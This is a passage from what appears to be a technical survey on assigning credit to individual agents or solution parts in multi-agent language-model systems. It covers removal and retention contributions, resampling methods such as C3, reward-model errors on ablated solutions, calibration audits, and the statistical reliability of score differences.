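A default such as "I don't know" can even replace a final solver's answer. The subtracted score would then be almost the same for any problem, so the solver's contribution would be close to the shared reward minus a constant.

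The remaining choice, which follows the aristocrat utility, is to draw fresh outputs from the same part and subtract their average score. Ben-Gal and Tong call this *retention*, because the part stays in the system, and contrast it with *removal*. Retention is defined for every system, even a chain that stops working without one of its middle agents, whereas removal is defined only if the system still runs without the part.

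Ben-Gal and Tong's router example shows the difference. Removal gave the first agent 0 when both answers were right and −0.8 when only the second was. If we assume the first agent is right 60% of the time, retention gives it 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32 when both answers are right, because its answer is better than its average, and −0.48 when only the second is right.

Retention doesn't measure how much a system needs a part. A planner that writes the same good plan every time has a retention contribution of exactly zero, even if the solver fails without it. More generally, retention contributions average to zero over a part's own outputs, so averaging them over many problems gives roughly zero for every part. This is what we want in training, because a planner whose plans are all equally good has nothing to learn from comparing them. Retention can still help explain a particular failure. *Causal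 Agent Replay* (2026) looks for the step that caused an agent to fail by resampling steps under the same policy and measuring how the outcomes shift.

In a chain, the later parts must be regenerated for each fresh sample, or the reward model will score a new plan followed by a solution to the old one. Deshmukh and colleagues separate a part's direct effect on the reward from its indirect effect through the agents that read it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a planner's direct effect is zero and its whole contribution comes through the solver.

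### Replaying a run from one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, carry out this resampling for teams of language-model agents. Their method, C3, records everything the agents read and write. To credit one message, it takes these steps:

1. Return to the point in the record just before the message.
2. Have the same agent write several alternative messages from the same context.
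3. Run the rest of the team to the end after each alternative, once or several times, and average the rewards.
4. Subtract from each alternative's average the mean for the other alternatives.

The result is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool outputs, memory and decisions about which agent acts next. If something random is missing, C3 can sample it again, but this adds noise. If a run has changed something outside the record that text cannot restore, such as an external database, the result is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

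C3 trains on the alternatives and also uses them as one another's baselines, which can reduce the number of messages it needs. With two plans and four solutions to each, the agents write 10 messages, whereas eight independent runs of the same two agents would take 16. But the number of continuations grows with the number of messages to be credited, and each continuation needs a reward. Deshmukh and colleagues consider this a heavy load when each reward takes a lot of computation. Their alternative, COSAC, also samples continuations but estimates their rewards with a sum of one term per agent, fitted to the rewards already collected. This saves reward calls, but separate terms can't represent parts that depend on each other, so the researchers add terms for pairs of agents where such interactions matter.

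A learned critic can avoid the continuations altogether. Ben-Gal and Tong train one on logged runs by hiding random subsets of the agents' outputs and having the critic predict the reward from the rest. They prove that if the critic doesn't see agent i's output, the critic's errors don't change the average update for agent i, though they do carry over in full to the scores when the critic is used for attribution.

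Chen and colleagues' test of a different critic, a small network that scored each alternative message directly, suggests how large such errors might be. They compared its rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per message. The critic's rank correlation with the reference was 0.29, compared with 0.69 for C3 with four continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best result this test allows. The critic had trained on only 400 decision points, but retraining it on two and four times as many runs did not close the gap.

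### The offset between removal and retention

Write Q(a) for the expected reward when an agent sends message a and the rest of the team runs afterwards. Let Q(∅) be the expected reward after an empty message and Q̄ the average over messages that the agent would normally send. The removal contribution then splits in two:

$$Q(a)-Q(\varnothing) = \underbrace{\big[Q(a)-\bar Q\big]}_{\text{retention}} + \underbrace{\big[\bar Q-Q(\varnothing)\big]}_{\text{offset } B}$$

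In the planner example, 0.30 = −0.05 + 0.35. The offset doesn't contain *a*, so it is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point.

The first proposition in *The Trace Is the State* traces this offset to a change in what later agents read. Let P be the distribution of what a later agent reads when the earlier agent is present, P′ the distribution after an empty message, and V(o) the expected reward when the later agent reads o. Then

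$$|B| \le (\max V - \min V)\cdot \text{TV}(P,P')$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the later agent reads the message word for word, TV is at least one minus the probability that the earlier agent sends an empty message. Agents almost never send empty messages, so TV is close to 1 and the bound only limits B to the range of V. More samples estimate Q(∅) more precisely, but they don't shrink B, because B is a real difference between two situations.

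The offset doesn't affect comparisons within one decision point. In the example, a plan that scores 0.90 has a removal contribution of 0.40 and a retention contribution of 0.05, each 0.10 more than for the plan that scores 0.80. But the offset can distort comparisons between decision points. Suppose the solver averages 0.85 on a second problem, with or without a plan (these numbers are also invented). A plan that scores 0.95 there earns 0.10 under both definitions. Removal therefore ranks this unusually good plan below the mediocre plan from the first problem, which earned 0.30.

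Chen and colleagues call B a bias because they want to compare messages, but B is the number we need if we want to know whether to keep the planner.

They measured the offset by emptying the first agent's message at 150 decision points in a three-agent mathematics team. At the 52 points where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the alternatives earned different rewards, the offset averaged only +0.02, but its absolute value averaged 0.20. Some of that 0.20 must be sampling noise, because the average with the agent present comes from 16 right-or-wrong outcomes per point, and taking absolute values makes errors in either direction look like bias. At 22 of the 23 points where the message was influential but the alternatives did equally well, the offset was exactly zero, mostly because the team always solved the problem or always failed. Replacing the empty message with a fixed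 placeholder made no detectable difference, but that comparison used a check of the final answer, so it doesn't show that a reward model would score a blank and a placeholder alike.

The offset also matters for CCPO. CCPO passes the Thinker's contributions through a bounded function, then subtracts their mean over the runs on the same prompt. This centring removes most of the information the solo runs provide about the prompt. Without the bounded function, the Thinker would receive the centred shared reward plus noise from the solo runs, apart from a final rescaling.

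### Which stand-in to use

The table compares the options for replacing part i in a chain of n parts, where m is the number of fresh samples. For defaults and fresh samples, we assume the later parts are re-run.

| Stand-in | What the contribution compares | Extra work | When it fails | Text to be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The same text with and without the part's words | 1 scoring | Later parts have read part i | May be disjointed or change its meaning |
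| Blank or empty message | The same, with a visible gap | 1 scoring | Later parts have read part i | Least like ordinary responses |
| Deletion and re-run | The system with and without the part | n − i generations, 1 scoring | The rest can't run, or gives no answer | A complete solution from a smaller system |
| Fixed default | This output and the default | n − i generations, 1 scoring | No sensible default exists | Ordinary, if the default is |
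| Fresh samples | This output and the part's usual output | m(n − i + 1) generations, m scorings | We can't restore the state before part i | The same kind as the complete solution |

The replacement should depend on what the score will be used for. Removing a part and re-running whatever read its output tests whether the system needs that part. Training a part should instead use fresh samples of its output and let the later parts respond to them. This also works for a final solver, and the reward model scores only intact texts. If re-running takes too much compute for training, a learned critic that doesn't see the part's output is safer than deleting text that later parts have already used.

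When no later part has used the output as input, as in DeCoRL's parallel design, the output can be deleted without re-running anything. Replacing a part with a blank makes sense for units too small to regenerate separately, such as phrases within a sentence, but only after testing how the reward model scores text with gaps.

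## Testing whether the reward model can score ablated solutions

Deleting or blanking a part can leave a text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. To see how a bad score for that text affects a contribution, write s\*(y) for the true score of a text y and e(y) for the reward model's error, so that s(y) = s\*(y) + e(y). Then

$$C_i = \underbrace{\big[s^*(\text{full}) - s^*(\text{without } i)\big]}_{\text{true contribution}} + e(\text{full}) - e(\text{without } i)$$

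For a reward model trained on comparisons, the true scores are those that make the Bradley-Terry formula match labellers' choices. The error e(y) is what remains after averaging over repeated scorings, so it excludes random variation.

If the reward model makes the same error on both texts, the error cancels. But suppose it scores complete solutions exactly and scores any solution with a missing part 0.5 too low. The table shows the effect on three parts of a solution whose true score is 2.0.

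| Part | True score without it | True contribution | Measured score without it | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the equations | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Repeats the question | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds a false remark | 2.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Every part's contribution rises by 0.5. The repetition looks like an improvement that 62% of labellers would favour, and the false remark looks helpful. An engineer who removes only parts with negative contributions would keep all three. If the reward model instead scored incomplete text 0.5 too high, the repetition would look harmful and the solving step's contribution would be 0.7 instead of 1.2.

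The parts can end up in the wrong order if the reward model's penalty for an incomplete solution depends on which part is missing. For example, if it takes off 1.5 for a missing final line and nothing for a missing middle step, the final line can outrank a step that matters more. A fixed penalty doesn't change the order, and neither does an error in the complete solution's score, because each adds the same amount to every part's contribution.

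### Why training on full responses leaves partial scores open

In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) study systems in which a reward model scores an unfinished response to help choose its next token. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may give a partial response any score.

A response's score can be split into one reward per token, but the preference data constrain only the total, so there are many more unknowns than equations. A reward model could give zero to every unfinished response and the right score to every finished one, and still reach the lowest possible loss. With such a model, if removing a part made the solution count as unfinished, that part's contribution would be s(full), which is just the shared reward. The same argument applies to solutions with a gap in the middle,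 since the loss doesn't include those either.

The theorem concerns what the loss permits. A real network uses the same weights for damaged and intact text, so some of what it learns about one should carry over to the other, but only experiments can show how much.

Rashid and colleagues ran a small test on 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the full pairs, and on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones. Each figure is based on at most about ten pairs, so the drop from 80% to 50% is a difference of about three pairs.

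### An early measurement on teams of agents

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) could measure such errors exactly in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* because they used simulated games with known rewards. Their method trains a network to predict the team's reward from the state of the game and the actions of all the agents. Each agent then earns the aristocrat utility, in which the subtracted average is computed from the network's predictions. Many of these predictions are for combinations of actions that the agents have rarely or never tried.

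In one game, rovers on a 10-by-10 grid spread out to cover a set of landmarks. With three rovers, the learned network worked as well as the exact reward. In larger teams, agents trained on the exact reward still learned good policies. Those trained with the network did worse, but better than COMA's agents.

To find out why, Castellini and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the true rewards, both on combinations that the trained agents produced and on combinations drawn uniformly from all possible ones. On the uniform sample, the average error and its spread both grew with the number of rovers. In a second game, where predators chase a single prey, the errors stayed low and the learned version performed almost as well as the exact one. So errors on unfamiliar combinations probably explain much of the shortfall. Castellini and colleagues also suspect that the rovers settled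 into mediocre policies before the network became accurate.

They then added artificial noise to the rewards in the subtracted term. Normal and uniform noise, which is as likely to raise a reward as to lower it, mostly averaged out. Masking some of the rewards made the contributions wrong, especially in the rover game, where most combinations earn some reward. A reward model that penalizes incomplete text makes a similar one-sided error, and averaging over more solutions doesn't remove it.

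### Mathematics solutions with half the steps missing

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed pieces of worked mathematics solutions and measured how much four reward models' scores changed. Two of the models were process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were an outcome reward model and a process reward model, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Process reward models score each step of a solution, so the researchers used the last step's score as the score of the whole solution. The problems came from five collections, ranging from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to competition problems (OlympiadBench).

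They tested four removals: the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, and all of the steps, which left only the boxed final answer. They measured the absolute change in the smaller Skywork model's score, using 32 solutions to each question. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the last half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half. Leaving only the boxed answer changed them most, particularly on OlympiadBench and MATH500.

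Two other edits kept a question in place but made it inconsistent with the solution. Pairing a solution with another problem's question changed the scores moderately. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them more, especially on GSM8K.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mainly assess whether a text is coherent, and much less whether it solves the problem. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason. It splits the score gap between two responses into the part that would remain if the prompt were unknown and the additional part that the prompt accounts for. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training can widen the total gap through the prompt-free part alone, for example by rewarding length or format. If that happens, removing a step that the problem requires may lower the score only slightly,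 as long as the remaining text reads well.

But a large change in score may be correct. A solution without its second half is worse than the original, so its score should fall, and Xu and colleagues had no measure of how much it should fall.

Their selection test is more informative about the quality of the scores. A small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the outcome reward model picked one. Averaged over four collections, 35.2% of its picks were right, compared with 24.8% for a single unselected solution. When the reward model was given only the last half of each solution, 32.2% of its picks were right, and with only the first half, 32.6% were. It therefore kept more than 70% of its advantage with half the steps missing. When each solution was paired with the wrong question, 24.0% of its picks were right, slightly worse than no selection.

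So a reward model can rank damaged solutions usefully. But a contribution reward compares a damaged solution with an intact one, and all eight candidates in this test had the same kind of damage. A fixed penalty of 0.5 on incomplete text would have lowered all eight scores equally and left every pick unchanged.

### How well the beginning of a response predicts its final score

The most encouraging figures come from Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. Their method writes a response in blocks of 32 tokens and keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each block. On 50 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, they compared a reward model's score for the unfinished response with its score for the finished one. The Pearson correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.84, which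 means that after the third block about 92% of pairs of responses were in the same order under both scores.

These figures offer only limited support for contribution rewards. Responses had at most 128 tokens, so the partial response after three blocks contains most of the same words as the full response. Subtracting 0.5 from every partial score would leave the correlation unchanged, so the correlation doesn't rule out a fixed penalty on partial responses. And if the correlation is across prompts, the prompt-only offset will inflate it, because both scores for a prompt include that offset.

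Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes that offset, and ordinary reward models then do much worse. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They identified the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when given full responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each, where chance is 50%. Reward models that Nikulkov trained to score unfinished text reached up to 89%, so the first halves contained enough information to do better.

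Nikulkov took the half-way scores mid-text, without the marker that normally ends a response. An ablated solution can end with this marker, which might make its score more reliable.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found similarly low agreement for much shorter beginnings. Existing reward models scored the beginning of the preferred response higher 57% of the time when it was five tokens long and 60% when it was 50.

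### Beginnings of solutions and solutions with a hole

Most of these tests cut off the end of a response. The remaining text reads like an unfinished draft, since each sentence follows from earlier ones that are still there and a writer could continue from the last one. A contribution reward often removes something from the middle instead. The remaining text may then refer to a missing "equation 2", but it still has an ending and an answer. A reward model might mark it down heavily for the broken reference, or score it as if nothing were missing because it ends properly. We can't tell which from tests that cut off the end.

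In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) come closest to testing this. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human labellers had approved every step and deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps that fell between 30% and 90% of the way through. In a solution of median length (13 steps), the 10% deletion removes exactly one step, as a contribution reward might.

Three language models acted as judges, following written instructions to rate how complete each solution's reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the middle steps missing, the average rating stayed around 3. The ratings also ordered the solutions poorly. At the heaviest deletion, the rank correlation between o4-mini's ratings and the reference ratings was only 0.33. DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings were almost uncorrelated with the reference ratings when 10% or 30% of the steps were missing.

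The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, but for these ratings it could see the original solution and the deleted steps. A completeness rating is also narrower than an overall score. Still, if a reward model overrates solutions with missing steps this much, e(without i) is positive and middle steps get too little reward.

The same judges were better at detecting wrong steps. When Mittal and Arike replaced a step with an illogical version, the judges flagged it 83% to 95% of the time, but they also flagged 10% to 30% of correct steps.

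Newer judges still differ widely in how they treat damaged text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares five judges on 400 answers from an AI dental hygiene coach, 35 of which broke off early. All five judges gave the truncated answers lower marks for following instructions, but the drop ranged from 0.17 for Granite-4.2-30B to 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the truncated answers slightly higher marks for completeness, 0.807 against 0.781 for the others. With only 35 truncated answers, a gap this small doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol generally scores them higher, but we would expect them to score clearly lower on completeness.

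### An audit for ablated scores

The error in an ablated solution's score depends on the reward model and on what is missing, so anyone who wants to use contributions as measurements should test the reward model on their own ablated solutions. The test matters less for training, where these errors often cancel.

The test needs a labelled set of solution pairs. Each pair contains a complete solution from the system itself and an ablated version, made with the same code and the same stand-in for the removed part that the reward will use. The set should include different kinds of removal, such as an early step, a middle step and the final answer. Labellers see the two versions side by side and judge which is better. A verifier that checks only the final answer can't provide these labels.

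Language models can produce additional cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model rewrite a response to contain a chosen fault, then grade the result 0, 0.5 or 1 on each checklist item. People should check a sample of these grades, since the same model creates the fault and grades it. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes simpler edits that need no language model, such as dropping the last sentences or removing names.

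The next test is a calibration curve, which groups the pairs by measured contribution and shows how often labellers chose the complete solution in each group. If the reward model applies a sigmoid, its scores first need to be converted back to raw scores. A contribution of 1 should correspond to labellers choosing the complete solution 73% of the time. If they chose it only 55% of the time when the missing part was the final answer, the log-odds would be 0.2, and the reward model would be overstating these contributions by 0.8. With 400 comparisons in a group, the percentage is accurate to within about 5 points, or 0.2 in log-odds.

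Each type of removal needs its own curve. If the reward model overstates the contribution of final answers by 0.8 and understates the contribution of middle steps by 0.8, a single curve for all removals could look almost perfect.

Some removals have a known effect, so we don't need labellers to test the reward model on them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges with edits that should change a grade, such as reversing the meaning of an answer, and edits that should not, such as changing its layout. For contributions, the equivalent harmless edit is to remove a placebo, which is irrelevant text that we add to a solution and treat as a part.

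A placebo tests different things depending on the stand-in for the removed part. Suppose a solution scores 2.0, adding a sentence of filler raises the score to 2.1, and replacing the filler with a blank gives 1.7. If we delete the filler, we get the original solution back, so the filler's contribution is 0.1. This shows a small reward for length but doesn't test how the reward model scores damaged text, because the ablated solution is intact. If we leave a blank instead, the contribution is 0.4, of which 0.3 is a penalty for the blank.

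To test whether harmful parts get negative contributions, we can add a false statement to a correct solution. Removing the statement should raise the score. In a harder version, we replace a correct step with a wrong one, as Mittal and Arike did, and then remove the wrong step. The solution is then missing a step, so labellers have to decide whether that is better than having a wrong one.

| Test | Expected contribution | What a different result suggests |
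|---|---|---|
| Add filler, then delete it | Zero or slightly negative | The reward model rewards length |
| Add filler, then replace it with a blank | Zero or slightly negative | It also penalises blanks |
| Add a false statement, then delete it | Negative | It doesn't detect the error |
| Replace a step with a wrong one, then delete it | Whatever labellers decide | It weighs gaps and errors differently from people |
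| Delete a step that the solution needs | Positive | It doesn't detect the gap |

### Training the reward model on damaged text

If a reward model fails the audit, the most direct fix is to train it on incomplete text. Rashid and colleagues do this by cutting both responses in a labelled pair to the same length and assuming that the beginning of the preferred response is also preferred. With enough data, the difference between the model's scores for two beginnings gives the log-odds that the first belongs to the preferred response.

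One test used the reward model to guide text generation. With greedy selection of each token, training on partial pairs raised the average reward of Reddit summaries from 1.57 to 2.06, as scored by a separate reward model. On a dialogue task, the average stayed at −0.97. These results show that partial training can help with choosing the next token, but they are only indirect evidence that it makes contribution rewards more accurate.

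Xie and colleagues call the goal of such training *score consistency*. If one response scores at least as high as another, its beginning should also score at least as high as the other's beginning of the same length, whatever that length is. Their training increased agreement after 50 tokens only from about 60% to about 65%. It can also have side effects, because the quality of a response's beginning may not match the quality of the whole. When Xie and colleagues trained on the inherited labels alone, a language model guided by the reward model wrote a recipe containing "Stir stir stir". Their full method drops pairs whose inherited label conflicts with a second reward model's scores.

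Training on pairs of equal length has a more basic limitation for contribution rewards. Adding a fixed amount to the scores of all beginnings of a given length doesn't change the loss for those pairs. The reward model therefore learns to rank damaged texts against one another, but not how far each should score below a complete solution, which is the distance a contribution depends on.

Nikulkov's method connects intermediate scores to the final score by adding two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One is on the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other is on the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. Ideally, the score at each point then equals the average final score of responses with the same beginning. In the largest model, accuracy on the first halves of responses rose from 60% to 89%, but in a 1.7-billion-parameter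 model it rose only from 52% to 58%. Accuracy on full responses stayed within a percentage point of the original. The intermediate scores only approximated the averages, with smaller errors for longer beginnings.

These scores also change what a contribution means. When we remove the last part of a solution, the reward model estimates how good the solution would be if someone finished it in the usual way. The contribution therefore compares the removed part with a typical one, so it measures retention rather than removal. "Typical" here refers to the responses in the reward model's training data, which may differ from what the current policy would write.

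All three methods train on the beginnings of solutions, so they may not help with solutions that have holes. For those, we could make ablated solutions in the same way as for the audit and train on labelled comparisons, both between two ablated solutions and between an ablated solution and a complete one. Always marking the complete solution as better would save labelling work, but it would teach the reward model that even useless parts are valuable, which is the error we are trying to remove.

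### Correcting scores, combining reward models and refusing to score

If we have too few labels for training, we can correct the contributions using the calibration curves. For example, if the reward model overstates the contribution of final answers by 0.8, we subtract 0.8 from those contributions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) addresses the same problem in methods that explain a classifier's decision by hiding parts of its input. Replacing those parts with black pixels or mask tokens takes the input outside the training distribution, so the explanation may reflect the hiding itself. Calibration rescales the classifier's outputs without changing its weights.

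Such a correction can fix the average for each type of removal, but it can't add missing information. If a reward model gives the same score whichever middle step we remove, the corrected scores will also be the same. The curves also go out of date as training changes the solutions.

Combining several reward models reduces errors that they don't share. But reward models trained only on complete responses all lack training on ablated solutions, so they may well err in the same direction when scoring them. All three of Mittal and Arike's judges rated incomplete solutions too highly, so their average rating would also have been too high. Mittal and Arike recommend agreement among judges as a secondary check, but agreement is only weak evidence that a score is right, although disagreement is a good reason to distrust it.

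The last option is to leave some ablated solutions unscored. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to runs that hit the token limit before finishing, on the grounds that they are too incomplete to grade reliably. For a contribution reward, a fixed score is a poor substitute for s(without i), because the part would then earn the shared reward minus a constant. When a type of removal fails the audit and we can't correct it, fresh samples of the part's output are a better substitute.

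## Measuring and reducing noise in the score difference

Besides a reward model's fixed error on damaged text, measured contributions vary at random, so the same part can look helpful one time and harmful the next. Averaging reduces this variation only if we repeat the step that causes it.

### Where the random variation comes from

Some reward models are *generative judges*, language models that write their score or verdict as text. They usually sample their words, so a judge may give the same solution 7 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next. If we remove a part and re-run the later ones, they also write a different solution each time, and its quality varies.

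Training a reward model also involves chance, such as the random seed that sets the order of the examples. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for one answer, about who created Superman, varied widely. Some of this variation is probably harmless here, because a contribution is the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels.

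Scores can also depend on wording that shouldn't matter. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judges two sets of instructions with the same meaning. In 5 of 20 cases, the judge's most frequent verdict changed with the instructions.

A standard reward model doesn't sample words, so it is deterministic apart from tiny numerical differences. Averaging repeated scores of the same text therefore leaves the error essentially unchanged. To see how much of the error comes from chance in training, we have to train more reward models with different seeds. Repeatability also isn't evidence of accuracy, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people.

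### How repeatable judges are

On some tasks, judges score consistently. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, had GPT-OSS-120B score the same answers five times. The judge gave 86% to 90% of them the same score every time, even at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's word choice is). In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), twelve judges at temperature zero repeated their earlier verdicts at least 95.5% of the time.

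Contribution rewards are a harder case, because they compare two versions of the same solution. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the versions, but the three rankings of a table's versions hardly agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.36, and three unrelated rankings would average 0.33. Tied scores may have lowered W somewhat.

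Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero. Repeating the run moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of the prompts. The outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, and on only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Most contributions are small score differences, so they are closer to the ties, where outcomes changed most often.

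When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a second run, but the judge labeled 43.5% of the prompts as ties, up from 18.5%. A judge that labels most small differences as ties is repeatable but of little use for measuring contributions.

Averages over many problems are less noisy than single scores, but still not exact. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 200 answers per task ten times. The uncertainty in the averages was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking.

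### The variance of a difference

Let X be the measured score of the complete solution and Y that of the ablated one. Over repeated measurements, X deviates from its mean by x and Y by y, so the difference deviates by x − y. Squaring gives x² + y² − 2xy, and averaging over measurements gives

$$\text{Var}(X-Y)=\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance equals ρσ_Xσ_Y, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If both scores have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ).

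Suppose the error in each score has a standard deviation σ of 0.10. If the two errors are independent, the contribution has a standard deviation of √0.02 = 0.141, larger than that of either score. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation falls to √0.004 = 0.063, because an error that raises one score usually raises the other and partly cancels when the scores are subtracted.

Averaging k independent pairs of scores divides the standard deviation by √k. For a true contribution of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero, we need

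$$k \ge \left(\frac{2\,\sigma_{X-Y}}{0.05}\right)^2$$

We need 32 pairs with independent errors, or 7 with correlated errors, for the true contribution to equal two standard errors. At those sample sizes, the measured contribution still falls short of two standard errors about half the time. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, we need 65 pairs with independent errors or 13 with correlated errors.

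In Yagubyan's measurements, two small, older OpenAI models acting as judges scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale, and the repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. The answers in each pair were close in quality, and for one judge their average scores differed by 0.36 points. Detecting a gap of that size at two standard errors takes 23 pairs of scores.

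These formulas describe noise in the reward. Noise in a training update also depends on the policy.

### Why two reliable scores can have an unreliable difference

Whether a given amount of noise matters depends on how much the true contributions vary. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in measured values that comes from true differences, so it is 1 without noise and 0 when there is nothing but noise. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the classical formula for a difference between two scores:

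$$\rho_D=\frac{\rho_{11}+\rho_{22}-2\rho_{12}}{2-2\rho_{12}}$$

Here ρ₁₁ and ρ₂₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and ρ₁₂ is their correlation across solutions. The formula assumes that both scores have the same variance and that their errors are independent. With reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8,

$$\rho_D=\frac{0.9+0.9-1.6}{2-1.6}=\frac{0.2}{0.4}=0.5$$

Half of the variance in the contributions is then noise, although only a tenth of the variance in each score is.

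In the earlier calculation, correlation between the two texts' errors when we score the same pair repeatedly reduced the noise. This formula uses the correlation between the two scores across many solutions, which lowers the reliability of the difference. This correlation is high because a good solution usually stays fairly good after losing one part, and a bad one stays bad. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared quality but not the noise.

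If the errors are also positively correlated, the classical formula underestimates the reliability of the difference. Suppose each score's variance is scaled to 1, so that its error variance is 0.1. An error correlation of 0.8 then accounts for 0.08 of the 0.8 covariance between the scores, which leaves 0.72 for true quality. The true contributions have a variance of 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.44 = 0.36 out of a total of 0.40, so the reliability is 0.9. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2026) estimates such error correlations instead of assuming they are zero. It also notes that the professional standards for educational and psychological testing require people who act on differences between scores to report the reliability of those differences.

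Psychologists know this problem from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and slow down when the word names a different colour. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, average reaction times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93. The slowdown, calculated from differences between those times or by a related regression, had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25.

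Yet the Stroop effect is one of the most dependable findings in psychology. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains that when an effect is similar in everyone, it is easy to replicate but hard to use for ranking people. In the same way, if a module adds exactly 0.3 to every solution, we can measure its average contribution precisely, but the reliability of its individual contributions is zero. To decide whether to keep the module, we need the standard error of its average contribution. Reliability matters when we want to know which solutions the module helped most, or which of its outputs were better than others.

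Mohiyeddini, who argues against relying on score differences, concedes that they can be accurate when true changes vary a lot compared with the errors. If the two scores in the example correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the reliability of the difference would be 0.8.

### How many continuations a message needs

When later parts have to be re-run, their randomness is often the main source of noise. Chen and colleagues derived this noise for C3, their method of replaying a run from one message. At one decision point, an agent writes n alternative messages, and the rest of the team continues c times from each, for a total of B = nc continuations (B is a budget here, not the earlier offset). Let σ² be the variance of the reward across repeated continuations from the same message.

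The average reward after one alternative has variance σ²/c. C3 subtracts the average for the other n − 1 alternatives, which has variance σ²/((n − 1)c). The continuations are independent, so the variances add:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c}=\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c(n-1)}=\frac{n^2\sigma^2}{B(n-1)}$$

With 16 continuations, the variance is 0.25σ² for two alternatives, 0.33σ² for four and 0.57σ² for eight. Two alternatives give the least noisy estimates but allow only one comparison, so we can't choose the number of alternatives from the formula alone.

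If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, σ² is 0.25. With four alternatives and four continuations per alternative, each message's credit still has a standard deviation of 0.29, which is large relative to the reward's range.

The formula doesn't contain the number of agents. But if a fixed budget covers a whole run, a longer run leaves fewer continuations for each decision point. For example, eight continuations are too few for two alternatives at each of five decision points.

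Across six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted noise. This close fit is not very surprising, since the formula follows from independence and Chen and colleagues estimated σ² from the same runs, but it does confirm that the continuations were independent in practice.

Chen and colleagues' rewards came from a check of the final answer, which adds no noise of its own. A generative judge adds its variance to σ². If we score each continuation q times, the average reward for one alternative has variance

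$$\frac{1}{c}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{q}\right)$$

Suppose the runs contribute 0.04 to the variance and the judge contributes 0.01. Scoring a single continuation twice lowers the variance from 0.05 to 0.045, while adding a second continuation and scoring each once lowers it to 0.025. Rescoring makes sense mainly when the judge is the larger source of noise or when continuations take much more compute than scores.

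### Testing reliability by splitting the measurements

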